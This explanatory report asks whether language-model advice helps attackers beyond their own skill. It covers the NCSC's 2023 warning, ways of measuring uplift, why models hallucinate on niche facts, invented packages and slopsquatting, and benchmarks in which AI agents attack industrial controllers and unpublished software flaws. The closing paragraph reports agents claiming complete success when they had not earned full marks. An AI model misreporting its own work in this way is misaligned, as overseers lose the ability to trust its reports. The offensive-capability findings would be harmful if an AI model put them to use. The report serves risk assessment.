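# Can advice from language models take attackers beyond their own skills, when the models are unreliable on specialised subjects?

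## What was the original warning, and what does it claim?

A large language model (LLM, or model) is a system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes text and code. The US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a system, to the general public in late 2022, and police and security agencies soon began to ask what criminals could learn from it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, gave an early answer in a blog post on 14 March 2023. The post, *ChatGPT and large language models*, was written by David C and Paul J, two of the NCSC's technical directors. Much of it deals with whether companies give away secrets by typing them into a chatbot. In one paragraph, David C and Paul J argue that a model might help criminals with attacks beyond their own abilities, but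 that its answers grow less reliable as the subject gets narrower, and a wrong answer might get the criminal noticed sooner.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day, as Guzman reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023). David C and Paul J were therefore referring to the previous generation of models when they wrote "current LLMs".

### The argument, step by step

In the warning's scenario, an attacker has already entered a network but is stuck. They may be unable to escalate privileges (gain more rights over the system than they came in with) or find the data they want. They describe the problem to a model and get back something like a search engine result with more context.

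David C and Paul J then allow for the answer being wrong. Models of the time gave convincing answers that might be only partly correct, "particularly as the topic gets more niche". A niche topic is a subject on which little public text exists, so that a model had little to learn from. The post's list of serious flaws in LLMs also includes hallucination: a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented command or product feature. (Some errors have a duller origin. The NCSC's *AI and cyber security*, a later guide, warns that the training text itself probably contains incorrect material.)

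The model's answers might help criminals carry out attacks they couldn't otherwise manage, or lead them to do something that would "hasten the detection of the criminal". Either way, the company that runs the model will probably keep the attacker's questions.

David C and Paul J hedged both claims with "might" and "may". They didn't estimate how often either outcome occurs, and they cited no case of either. The same attacker could even experience both in one evening, getting a good answer and later a disastrous one.

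The person in the example is not a beginner either, since someone inside a network has broken in or bought access from someone who did. The warning applies at the limit of a person's ability, whatever that limit is. A novice, someone with little or no training in the kind of attack concerned, is the extreme case, and people draw the line in different places. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold for cyberattacks at help for a "moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. The example's setting, deep inside a network, has held up fairly well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

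The remark about stored questions is a separate argument. A wrong answer may expose the attacker to the victim, but a stored question may expose the attacker to the model's provider even when the answer was correct. The provider may not read the question, or may read it too late to stop the attack. But David C and Paul J had pointed out, in their advice to companies, that a provider's staff may be able to read queries, and that several queries under one login can reveal more than any one of them.

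The storage argument also holds only if the attacker uses a model on someone else's machine. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so the developer can't see how it is used and no provider receives the questions. In 2023, David C and Paul J described running one's own model as "likely to be highly expensive". But by November 2026, the NCSC was listing cheap and capable open models among the reasons attacks had become less costly to mount, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

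### Experts, malware and the word "low"

David C and Paul J were more definite about malware (hostile software), which they discussed just before the paragraph on advice. They thought models were better suited to simple tasks than complex ones, and mainly useful for saving time for experts, who can check the output. An expert writing complex malware would do better to start from scratch than to spend hours correcting a model's attempt, though they expected that balance to change as models improved. An expert who could write highly capable malware could probably also coax a model into producing some. They rated the risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware as "low".

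That "low" applies only to writing malware. The same summary lists attackers using the models' advice to try techniques new to them, along with more convincing phishing emails, as things "we might see" in the near term. In the trade press, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calms Fears Over ChatGPT Threat* blurred this distinction. It opened with a low risk of such tools "democratizing cybercrime for the masses", a much broader reassurance than the NCSC had given, although it later quoted the passage about attacks beyond a criminal's abilities.

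The warning's wording is also more than three years old. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capability much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates it "highly likely" that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient.

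The malware discussion and the advice paragraph both depend on whether the user can check the model's answers. An expert can benefit from an unreliable model because they can discard the bad answers. An attacker who is stuck asks because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to recognise a bad one. If that is right, models give the least help to the attackers who most need it, and the NCSC's doubt has some force. That doubt depends as much on people's ability to check answers as on the models' reliability.

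OpenAI was making similar points about its own new model in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document. It warned that people who use the model outside their expertise will find its mistakes hard to spot. It also named hallucination and the small amount of text the model could take in at once as significant limits on its use in cyber operations. In a passage on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it described factual errors that could "sabotage or otherwise delay a threat actor". The NCSC's warning considers only success and detection as outcomes, and leaves out delay.

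Europol, the EU's police agency, focused more on what the chatbot made possible. Riehle writes in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* that Europol had experts test it in workshops and concluded, in a report at the end of March 2023, that criminals could use it to better understand various types of crime and then commit them.

### Uplift and baseline

To claim that a model takes someone beyond their own skills is to compare two situations. The usual word for the difference is uplift: how much more a person achieves with a model than with the help otherwise available. That other help is the baseline, and for an attacker it consists of search engines, forums and existing tools. In its simplest form:

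*uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline*

In an invented example, 100 attackers are stuck at the same point in the same kind of network. 20 of them get past it with the baseline alone, and 32 do when they also have a model. The uplift is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results in this form. It studies attack chains, where a chain is the whole series of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. On the easiest chain, it estimates 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, though its estimates were generally not statistically significant.

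A ratio gives a different impression. In the invented case it is 32/20, or 1.6. If success rose from 1 attacker in 100 to 3 in 100, the ratio would be 3 but the difference only 2 percentage points, so a headline about tripled success may describe attacks that still almost never work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents increases in expected harm in proportional terms. It also distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds) from volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (bigger and better defended victims). The subtraction above measures only efficacy uplift, so it would give zero for a model that left everyone's chances unchanged but led ten times as many people to attempt attacks.

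The answer also depends on the baseline. If only 5 of the hundred would succeed with no help at all, the same model gives an uplift of 27 points over that baseline instead of 12. Murray and colleagues set their baseline at negligible or no use of AI, while the developer's framework that refers to a "moderately skilled actor" counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

The NCSC's comparison also implies that the baseline is a search engine. If a model's answer is a search result with more context, the model adds only that context to what an attacker could already find. For some tasks in 2023, that may have been no help at all. Based on tests by outside experts, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for navigating a network.

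Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run experiments of this kind. (In an RCT, or randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the model.) Some had given the group without a model only basic internet search, while others had let it consult human experts. One interviewee said the comparison is "always relative to something". A realistic baseline also includes more help each year, as AI spreads into ordinary tools and open models improve, so measured uplift can shrink while attackers' absolute ability grows.

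Skill with the model also matters, and a novice attacker may already have it. Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used such a system, but quite possibly a good deal for the same person six months later.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies improvement, when the true effect may be nothing or may be harmful. It also lists contradictory uses of the term. OpenAI, for example, has used it to mean one model version's gain over another, with no people involved. Measuring uplift by subtraction allows for a negative result, which the wrong answers the NCSC described could produce.

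### Four outcomes of an answer

An answer can do less than rescue the attacker or give the attacker away. Four outcomes need separating.

- Right and usable: the attacker follows the answer and gets past the obstacle.
- Wrong and plainly failing: the attempt returns an error, or nothing happens. The attacker knows at once, and can ask again or go back to the search engine.
- Wrong and wasting time unnoticed: the attacker goes on trusting the answer and looks for the fault elsewhere. There is a harmless parallel in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), where hallucinations about the details of the laboratory equipment left volunteers substantially confused.
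- Wrong and exposing the attacker: the action sets off an alarm, or leaves a trace that the defender notices.

Only a wrong answer that exposes the attacker has the effect the NCSC suggested wrong answers might have. The hundred hypothetical cases can be divided by type of answer, once for a familiar topic and once for a niche one. The assumptions are that a usable answer always works, a plain failure returns the attacker to the baseline 20 per cent chance of success, lost time halves that chance, and exposure ends the attempt.

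| Outcome | Familiar topic: attackers | Of these, succeed | Niche topic: attackers | Of these, succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and usable | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong and plainly failing | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong and wasting time unnoticed | 20 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong and exposing the attacker | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 100 | 18 |

On the familiar topic, the model is wrong four times out of five but still gives an uplift of 12 points, because most of its errors have little effect. On the niche topic, 18 attackers succeed with the model and 20 would have succeeded without it, so the uplift is minus 2 points.

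But that last comparison understates the model's usefulness, because a search engine also finds little when there is little public text on a subject. If the baseline on the niche topic falls to 4 successes in 100 and the model's answers are as bad as before, between 7 and 8 attackers in 100 succeed with the model, nearly twice as many as without it. So a model's unreliability on niche topics does not by itself show that it is useless there. The model would also have to be less reliable than everything else the attacker could consult.

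An assessment also needs to measure the change in an attacker's chance of being detected, separately from success and again against the baseline. An attacker whose attempt simply fails can try again, but one whom the defender has noticed may lose access or be arrested. The baseline matters here because bad advice from a forum can also trigger an alarm. Even good advice can lead to detection, since an action may work as promised and still be conspicuous.

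The real shares depend on different kinds of fact. How often an answer is right depends on the model, on how much public text covers the subject, and on how closely the network resembles what that text describes. It also depends on refusals, which fall outside the four outcomes. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer at least once.

The same wrong answer from a model can fail obviously or waste hours, depending partly on whether the target returns a clear error and partly on the user's expertise. An expert may recognise an invented feature on sight, while a novice tries several variations of it.

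An attacker's risk of exposure depends mostly on the defender. On a network that nobody watches, an action that should have given the attacker away is just another failed attempt. If somebody is watching and each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, the chance of being detected at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Even errors that are harmless individually can therefore add up, provided that someone acts on the alarm before the attacker has finished.

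## Why are models less reliable on narrow technical subjects?

Three of the four outcomes begin with a wrong answer, and David C and Paul J expected more wrong answers as a topic narrows. The cause goes back to pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, when developers run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust it until it predicts well, word by word, what people wrote. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. On familiar subjects, the model mostly produces true sentences because people have written them so many times.

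Thousands of web pages explain what a "404" error means, so a model is far more likely to give the right explanation than any wrong one. The factory setting of an obscure piece of equipment might appear in only one manual. When the model gets such a setting wrong, the error looks convincing because the training text contains many settings for other equipment, from which the model can produce an answer of the right length with the right sort of name.

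In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

### The formal result

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, begin with a sorting problem. Imagine a pile of statements, half true and half false. A language model can sort them: call a statement true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and false otherwise. Leaving out some correction terms, they prove that

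*share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly*

A model that misclassifies 10 per cent of a set of true and false statements will produce falsehoods about 20 per cent of the time or more. If no pattern separates the true statements from the false ones, the model has only an even chance of classifying each one correctly, and nearly everything it says about the subject may be wrong.

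To estimate how many facts are like that, the paper builds on a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The method uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a naturalist catches 1,000 insects and 200 of them are the only specimen of their species in the net, the chance that the next insect belongs to a species not yet caught is about 20 per cent.

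In 2024 Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models, and the 2025 paper extends their result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem lowers this minimum by subtracting further terms. With a billion training statements and 364 wrong dates for every right one, two of these terms total about one percentage point, which brings the minimum to about 19 per cent. The last term measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between the model's probabilities and how often things turn out to be true, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small.

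The training text in this theorem contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher, because real text contains errors, as the NCSC has also warned.

The theorem fits technical subjects less well than birthdays, for two reasons. First, it covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, and only some technical facts are arbitrary. A model can infer a setting it has never come across if the product follows an industry convention, but it may be confidently wrong if the product departs from that convention. Second, the theorem assumes that people's questions come in the same proportions as the training text. Someone who is stuck has usually tried the common answers already, so their questions probably lean towards rare facts, where the error rate should be higher than average.

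### Why the model guesses

A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer. Developers try to teach that in post-training, the second stage, where they turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this training by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

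They propose stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model's expected score from answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability of being right. That is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from the scoring.

Human preferences may add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that these judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training can therefore reward a plausible but made-up answer more than an honest "not sure".

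Models do have some signal of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that the probabilities larger models give their answers are reasonably accurate on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by having it answer from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The dispute is largely about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure, which it does for somebody who needs an answer to get past an obstacle.

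### Kinds of technical error

The clearest examples come from ordinary programming. Programmers rarely write all their code themselves, and instead install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models often recommend packages, and anyone can check whether a package exists.

The simplest error is an invented name. The model puts together a package name that sounds right and belongs to nothing.

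Models can also use a real name in the wrong place. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that five models all generated instructions to install certain modules of Ember, a JavaScript framework. The modules exist, but Ember ships them only inside its main package, so they cannot be installed separately. Names can cause similar errors in Python, where the name a programmer types in a program may differ from the name of the package that provides it. Because of this mismatch, earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct lines of code as hallucinations. His hallucination rates fell by about a fifth when he fixed this and other faults.

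Models can also give outdated facts, because their training text stops at some date. The models Churilov tested suggested 14 npm packages whose publishers had withdrawn them before he ran his tests, so that advice may once have been right.

Errors are hardest to catch by looking things up when an answer's steps are each plausible but don't fit together. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a programmer's blog post, gives an example. The programmer asked for Python code that would handle several streams of data in a single thread, without ever pausing and without asking the operating system which stream was ready. These requirements conflict. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for almost four minutes and then confidently wrote code anyway, whereas GLM-5.2, a smaller model, pointed out the conflict after 12 seconds. This is one question on a personal blog, so it illustrates the error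 but doesn't show how often it occurs.

### Invented software packages

Invented names are the only kind of technical error that researchers have counted on a large scale. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released up to mid-2024. According to Churilov's account of the study, on average 5.2 per cent of package references from commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those from open models were to packages that did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

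In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same programming questions and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked every suspicious name against the live registries twice, using two methods each time.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented (%) | Answers with at least one invented package (%) | Requests with no usable code in reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
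| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones. Otherwise, rates have improved only slightly since 2024, when the best model already had a rate of 3.59 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini is worst in one column and best in the next, mainly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the requests. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. None of these five is among the strongest models of December 2026, and he didn't test models that could search the web.

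The models also invented packages more often when another language model had written the questions. Across all five models, 4.8 to 5.4 per cent of package mentions were invented for those questions, compared with 2.3 to 3.1 per cent for questions from Stack Overflow, a popular forum for programmers. Churilov cautiously suggests that the artificial questions are less like what the models saw in training. That fits the account of rare facts, but the study wasn't designed to test it, and the models may have trained on the questions he used.

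These inventions can hurt the people who trust them. An attacker can find out which names models tend to make up and register one of them with malware inside. A programmer who then follows the model's advice installs it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could catch users of several companies' models. (Four of these are Ember names, which no outsider can register.)

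Registering invented names to spread malware seems to be uncommon so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1 per cent) within about six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in one. He didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect people. He also found at least 23 suggested names that had carried malware until the registries removed it.

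Trying to install a package that nobody has registered normally returns an error, so most of the packages that models invent fail obviously. The dangerous ones are the few that somebody has registered, and a criminal who pastes a model's code into their own project runs the same risk as any other programmer.

Checking that a package exists is not enough. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 requests to coding models running on local machines and automatically flagged suspicious package names. Half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

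### Current hallucination rates

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, is a broader test than packages, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised, it deducts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not get right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. A rate of 59 per cent therefore does not mean that 59 per cent of all answers are false.

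That is the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at its highest effort setting. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra has the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, but it still guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported a lower rate, 50 per cent, for Astra's predecessor in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

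The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for correct answers, at 79 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so about 12 answers in 100 were wrong. Even the most knowledgeable model therefore guessed on more than half of the 21 questions in 100 that it failed to get right.

Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent, although 极客公园 reports 11 per cent for Carbon, perhaps at a different effort setting. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 per cent. A low rate is a sign of caution, and a model that knows very little may still have one.

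Models know far more than they did a year ago. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in late 2025 only four of the 40 models tested had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 67 probably understates the progress.

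The same company's overall ranking of models supports the complaint about scoring. AA-Omniscience makes up 15 per cent of that ranking, but only 5 of those 15 percentage points reward a model for not hallucinating. Astra could guess wrongly, rather than decline to answer, on most of the questions it missed and still come second overall.

None of this evidence measures advice on breaking into networks. The test's six domains include software engineering but not computer security, and a rate for general knowledge can't simply be applied to a specialised field such as industrial control systems. Rarity also isn't the only cause of error. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam asks easy questions repeatedly. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model got 92.4 per cent of them right every time, which means it got about one in 13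 wrong at least once.

### Search, documents, reasoning and declining

Web search can make models more reliable on rare facts. A model learns little from a manual that appears only once in its training text, but a search tool can find the answer if a single page has it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports that search tools help.

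On a niche subject, though, a web search may find nothing, a page about the wrong version, or a forum post that is itself wrong. The model must then either guess or say it doesn't know, and the usual scoring still favours guessing. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 made up an answer in 23 per cent of cases when the search tool failed, up from 7.58 per cent for the previous version, according to 极客公园. The user might reasonably believe that such an answer came from the web.

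Supplying a document, such as the product's manual, helps for the same reason and also works for text that was never public. But the model may still use the text incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which can be answered from the question alone. In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. A supplied document also doesn't fill in details that the user leaves out. If someone asks about a product without saying which version they have, the answer may be right for a different version. An attacker inside an unfamiliar network may not know which details matter, and no manual describes how that particular company set up its systems.

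Longer reasoning fixed the letter-counting. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and reliably found the single D. Reasoning helps when the model has the necessary facts and must combine them. It should therefore also catch some answers whose steps don't fit together, though four minutes of reasoning weren't enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Python request. Reasoning can't recover a default setting that was never in the training text. For that, the model needs a source or a way to test the setting.

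Combining the methods seems to work better than using any one alone, but the evidence is weak. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites a marketing firm's study in which search plus longer reasoning reduced the hallucination rate to 8.6 per cent. In the same study, telling the model to flag its uncertainty cut hallucinations by 26.9 per cent, leaving nearly three-quarters of them.

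A model that declines to answer avoids making a false statement but doesn't supply the correct answer. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 30 out of 100 niche questions. If it guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the rest, it gives 42 wrong answers, and if it guesses wrongly on only 4 per cent, it gives about 3. It answers 30 questions correctly either way. The more cautious model gives an attacker about 39 fewer wrong answers that could waste their time or set off an alarm, but the attacker still needs other sources for the questions it can't answer.

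## How do models do on specialised systems such as industrial controls?

Waterworks, factories and power stations run on programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. These controllers are a good public test of the NCSC's claim about niche topics, because they differ between manufacturers and little has been published about many of them. A command that works on one device can fail on another, so an answer that is right in general may be useless for a particular machine.

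### Exam questions and code

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) compared how models do on common and narrow subjects, using multiple-choice questions from professional certification exams. It took 80 per cent, a typical pass mark, as the standard of a human professional. The best models scored at or near 100 per cent on two older tests of general computer security. They also passed the questions on Cisco's widely used network equipment, and many models passed those on the general concepts of industrial security.

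The models scored lower on details. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the questions on a formal security standard for industrial systems, with 81 per cent. The best score on how to configure one company's security products was 62.4 per cent. The models therefore did better on industrial security in general than on a particular firm's settings, even though that firm's products mostly protect ordinary business networks.

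The samples are small. The test on the industrial standard had 53 questions, so a score of 81 per cent means 43 right answers, and the model would have failed with 42. The questions came from websites where exam candidates share them, and candidates tend to share the hard ones, so the scores may understate the models' ability. They may also overstate it, because the models may have been trained on the same web pages, and because multiple choice lets a model pick out an answer that it couldn't have produced unaided, while an attacker who is stuck has no list of options to give it.

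Keppler and colleagues also sorted the questions by how many models got them right, so it isn't surprising that scores were low on the hardest third. But on the hardest questions about the industrial standard, very large open-weight models did hardly better than small ones, as one would expect if those questions test rare, arbitrary facts.

The code that models write also shows gaps in their product knowledge. Many software packages for industrial equipment work with only one manufacturer's protocol, the rules its devices use to exchange messages. Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, audited 883 scripts that models had written for an earlier study of attacks on controllers. They made a table of the packages that public documentation lists for each manufacturer, and checked the scripts against it without running them.

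Among scripts aimed at a single manufacturer, 14.2 per cent tried to communicate through a package that the documentation doesn't list for that manufacturer. The loosest count, which also includes scripts naming several manufacturers and packages that are loaded but never used, was 20.4 per cent. As with the Ember modules, the names are real but used in the wrong place. A check for invented packages and functions rarely catches this kind of error. In a smaller sample, it missed 28 of the 29 scripts with errors specific to industrial equipment.

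The 14.2 per cent could be too high or too low. Rashid and colleagues took the intended manufacturer from the scripts' file names. For 318 scripts they could also work it out from the code, which lowered the share with a mismatch from 23.9 to 11.6 per cent. But their table covered only 7 of 24 common packages, so it will have missed some mismatches. A mismatch also doesn't prove that a script fails, because some sites have a device that translates between protocols.

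Nobody knows how often people make the same mistake. Only 28 human-written files could serve as a comparison, and none contained it. But most of the human-written code in the study came from the packages themselves or their tests, where the mistake would be unlikely.

### Reading about equipment and operating it

Attackers need more than correct facts to affect the equipment. Two of the 2026 studies tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out steps themselves, read the results and try again.

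*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks from digital substations, the points in a power grid where networked devices operate the switches and protect the lines. The agent had to interpret configuration files in 30 tasks, interpret recorded network traffic in another 30, and work with live, emulated equipment in the other 21. In some runs it had only general-purpose tools, and in others it also had specialised tools that handled the industrial protocols for it.

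| Model | Files, general tools (%) | Traffic, general tools (%) | Live equipment, general tools (%) | Live equipment, specialised tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 | 85.0 | 60.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 76.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 | 75.0 | 31.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 | 23.3 | 39.9 | 57.2 |

GPT-5.1 did best, solving 86.4 per cent of the tasks overall. With general tools, every model except the smallest was much better at reading about the equipment than at operating it. The models could interpret the terminology of the substation standard and could usually identify what was on the network. They had more trouble linking evidence from different sources, and often picked the wrong item when they tried to change something on a live device. Some wasted time repeating steps without progress, through no fault of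 a human user, when a tool returned unfamiliar output or failed without an error message.

The specialised tools closed most of the gap, because an expert had built the exact form of each request into software that every model could use. A model's poor recall of niche detail therefore matters less if somebody has already put that detail into a tool, although an attacker would first have to find or build one.

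The emulated devices in *CritBench* ran standard software rather than the manufacturers' own, so the test left out many of the product quirks that make industrial equipment hard to know. This limits its use as a check on the claim that models are unreliable on specialised subjects.

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) restored those quirks by using real controllers from four manufacturers. They connected each controller to four simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping a tank at the right level. Each of five models tried all 16 combinations three times, making 240 runs.

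Each agent had a network connection to the controller, a description of the process, a harmful goal and regular readings from the simulation. It also had public software for industrial protocols, but no information about which protocol the controller used or what its stored values meant. It had an hour and at most 100 actions to get the process into a harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds.

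| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

In all, 75 runs succeeded, or 31.3 per cent. GPT 5.5 accounted for half of the successes, and the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, about 19 per cent.

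Most failures happened at one of two points. In 98 runs, the agent never got any valid data out of the controller, and 96 of those runs were on two of the four devices. In 137 of the 142 runs that got past this point, the agent changed a value that affected the process. But in 62 of those 137, it then failed to hold the process in the harmful state. The controller's program counteracted the agents' changes, and some of the goals required keeping two quantities within limits at once.

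The first obstacle fits the NCSC's argument, because it depends on knowing a particular manufacturer's product. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value, and 30 reached the goal. The second obstacle has more to do with understanding the process. In a separate comparison on the two easier controllers, among runs that made a relevant change, more detailed readings raised the success rate from 44 to 64 per cent.

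GPT 5.5 had little trouble with the second obstacle, succeeding in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. Its other eight failures were all on the two awkward controllers, where it got a working connection in 16 of 24 attempts without being told which protocol to use. Most of this model's difficulty was therefore with the unfamiliar products.

Zhou and colleagues call such obstacles "eroding friction", because an agent can recover missing knowledge by trying things on the device and watching what happens. They can't say exactly what made the two controllers awkward. Each protocol appeared on only one device, so the cause could be the protocol, the public software for it or the device itself.

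### Flaws with no public description

A newly discovered software flaw is an extreme case of a niche topic because it may have no public description, whereas even an obscure controller usually has a manual.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested agents in five software environments for which nobody had published the flaw or its solution. Some contained still-unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately, and one was a variant they had built. They graded each attack from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

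Average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across the five environments, and from 0.04 to 0.60 across seven combinations of a model and the software that ran it. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, 0.59, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.04. In a separate experiment on the same environments, the newer GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.12 over 17 attacks. Telling it where in the code to look didn't help. In seven matched pairs of attacks, the one with the hint scored better once, worse twice and the same four times.

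The same researchers also tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws, and the systems succeeded in 161, 167 and 201 of the attacks, or 77 to 96 per cent. Heldt and colleagues warn against using the drop from these rates to those for the nonpublic flaws to measure how much models rely on having seen the answer. The two sets involved different models and different kinds of flaw, and the disclosed set was graded pass or fail. The researchers also chose the nonpublic software from their own areas of expertise, so it isn't a representative sample.

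The study shows that some models can make real progress on a flaw without a published solution to copy, and that doing well on public flaws does not guarantee this. A flaw with no public description could still, in principle, have been in the training data. The study gives less evidence about industrial equipment, because Heldt and colleagues did not name the software while its flaws remained unfixed.

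The agents' reports on their own work were unreliable too. Heldt and colleagues checked 12 attempts in which the agent claimed complete success at repairing the nonpublic software. Nine of those attempts had earned less than full marks.

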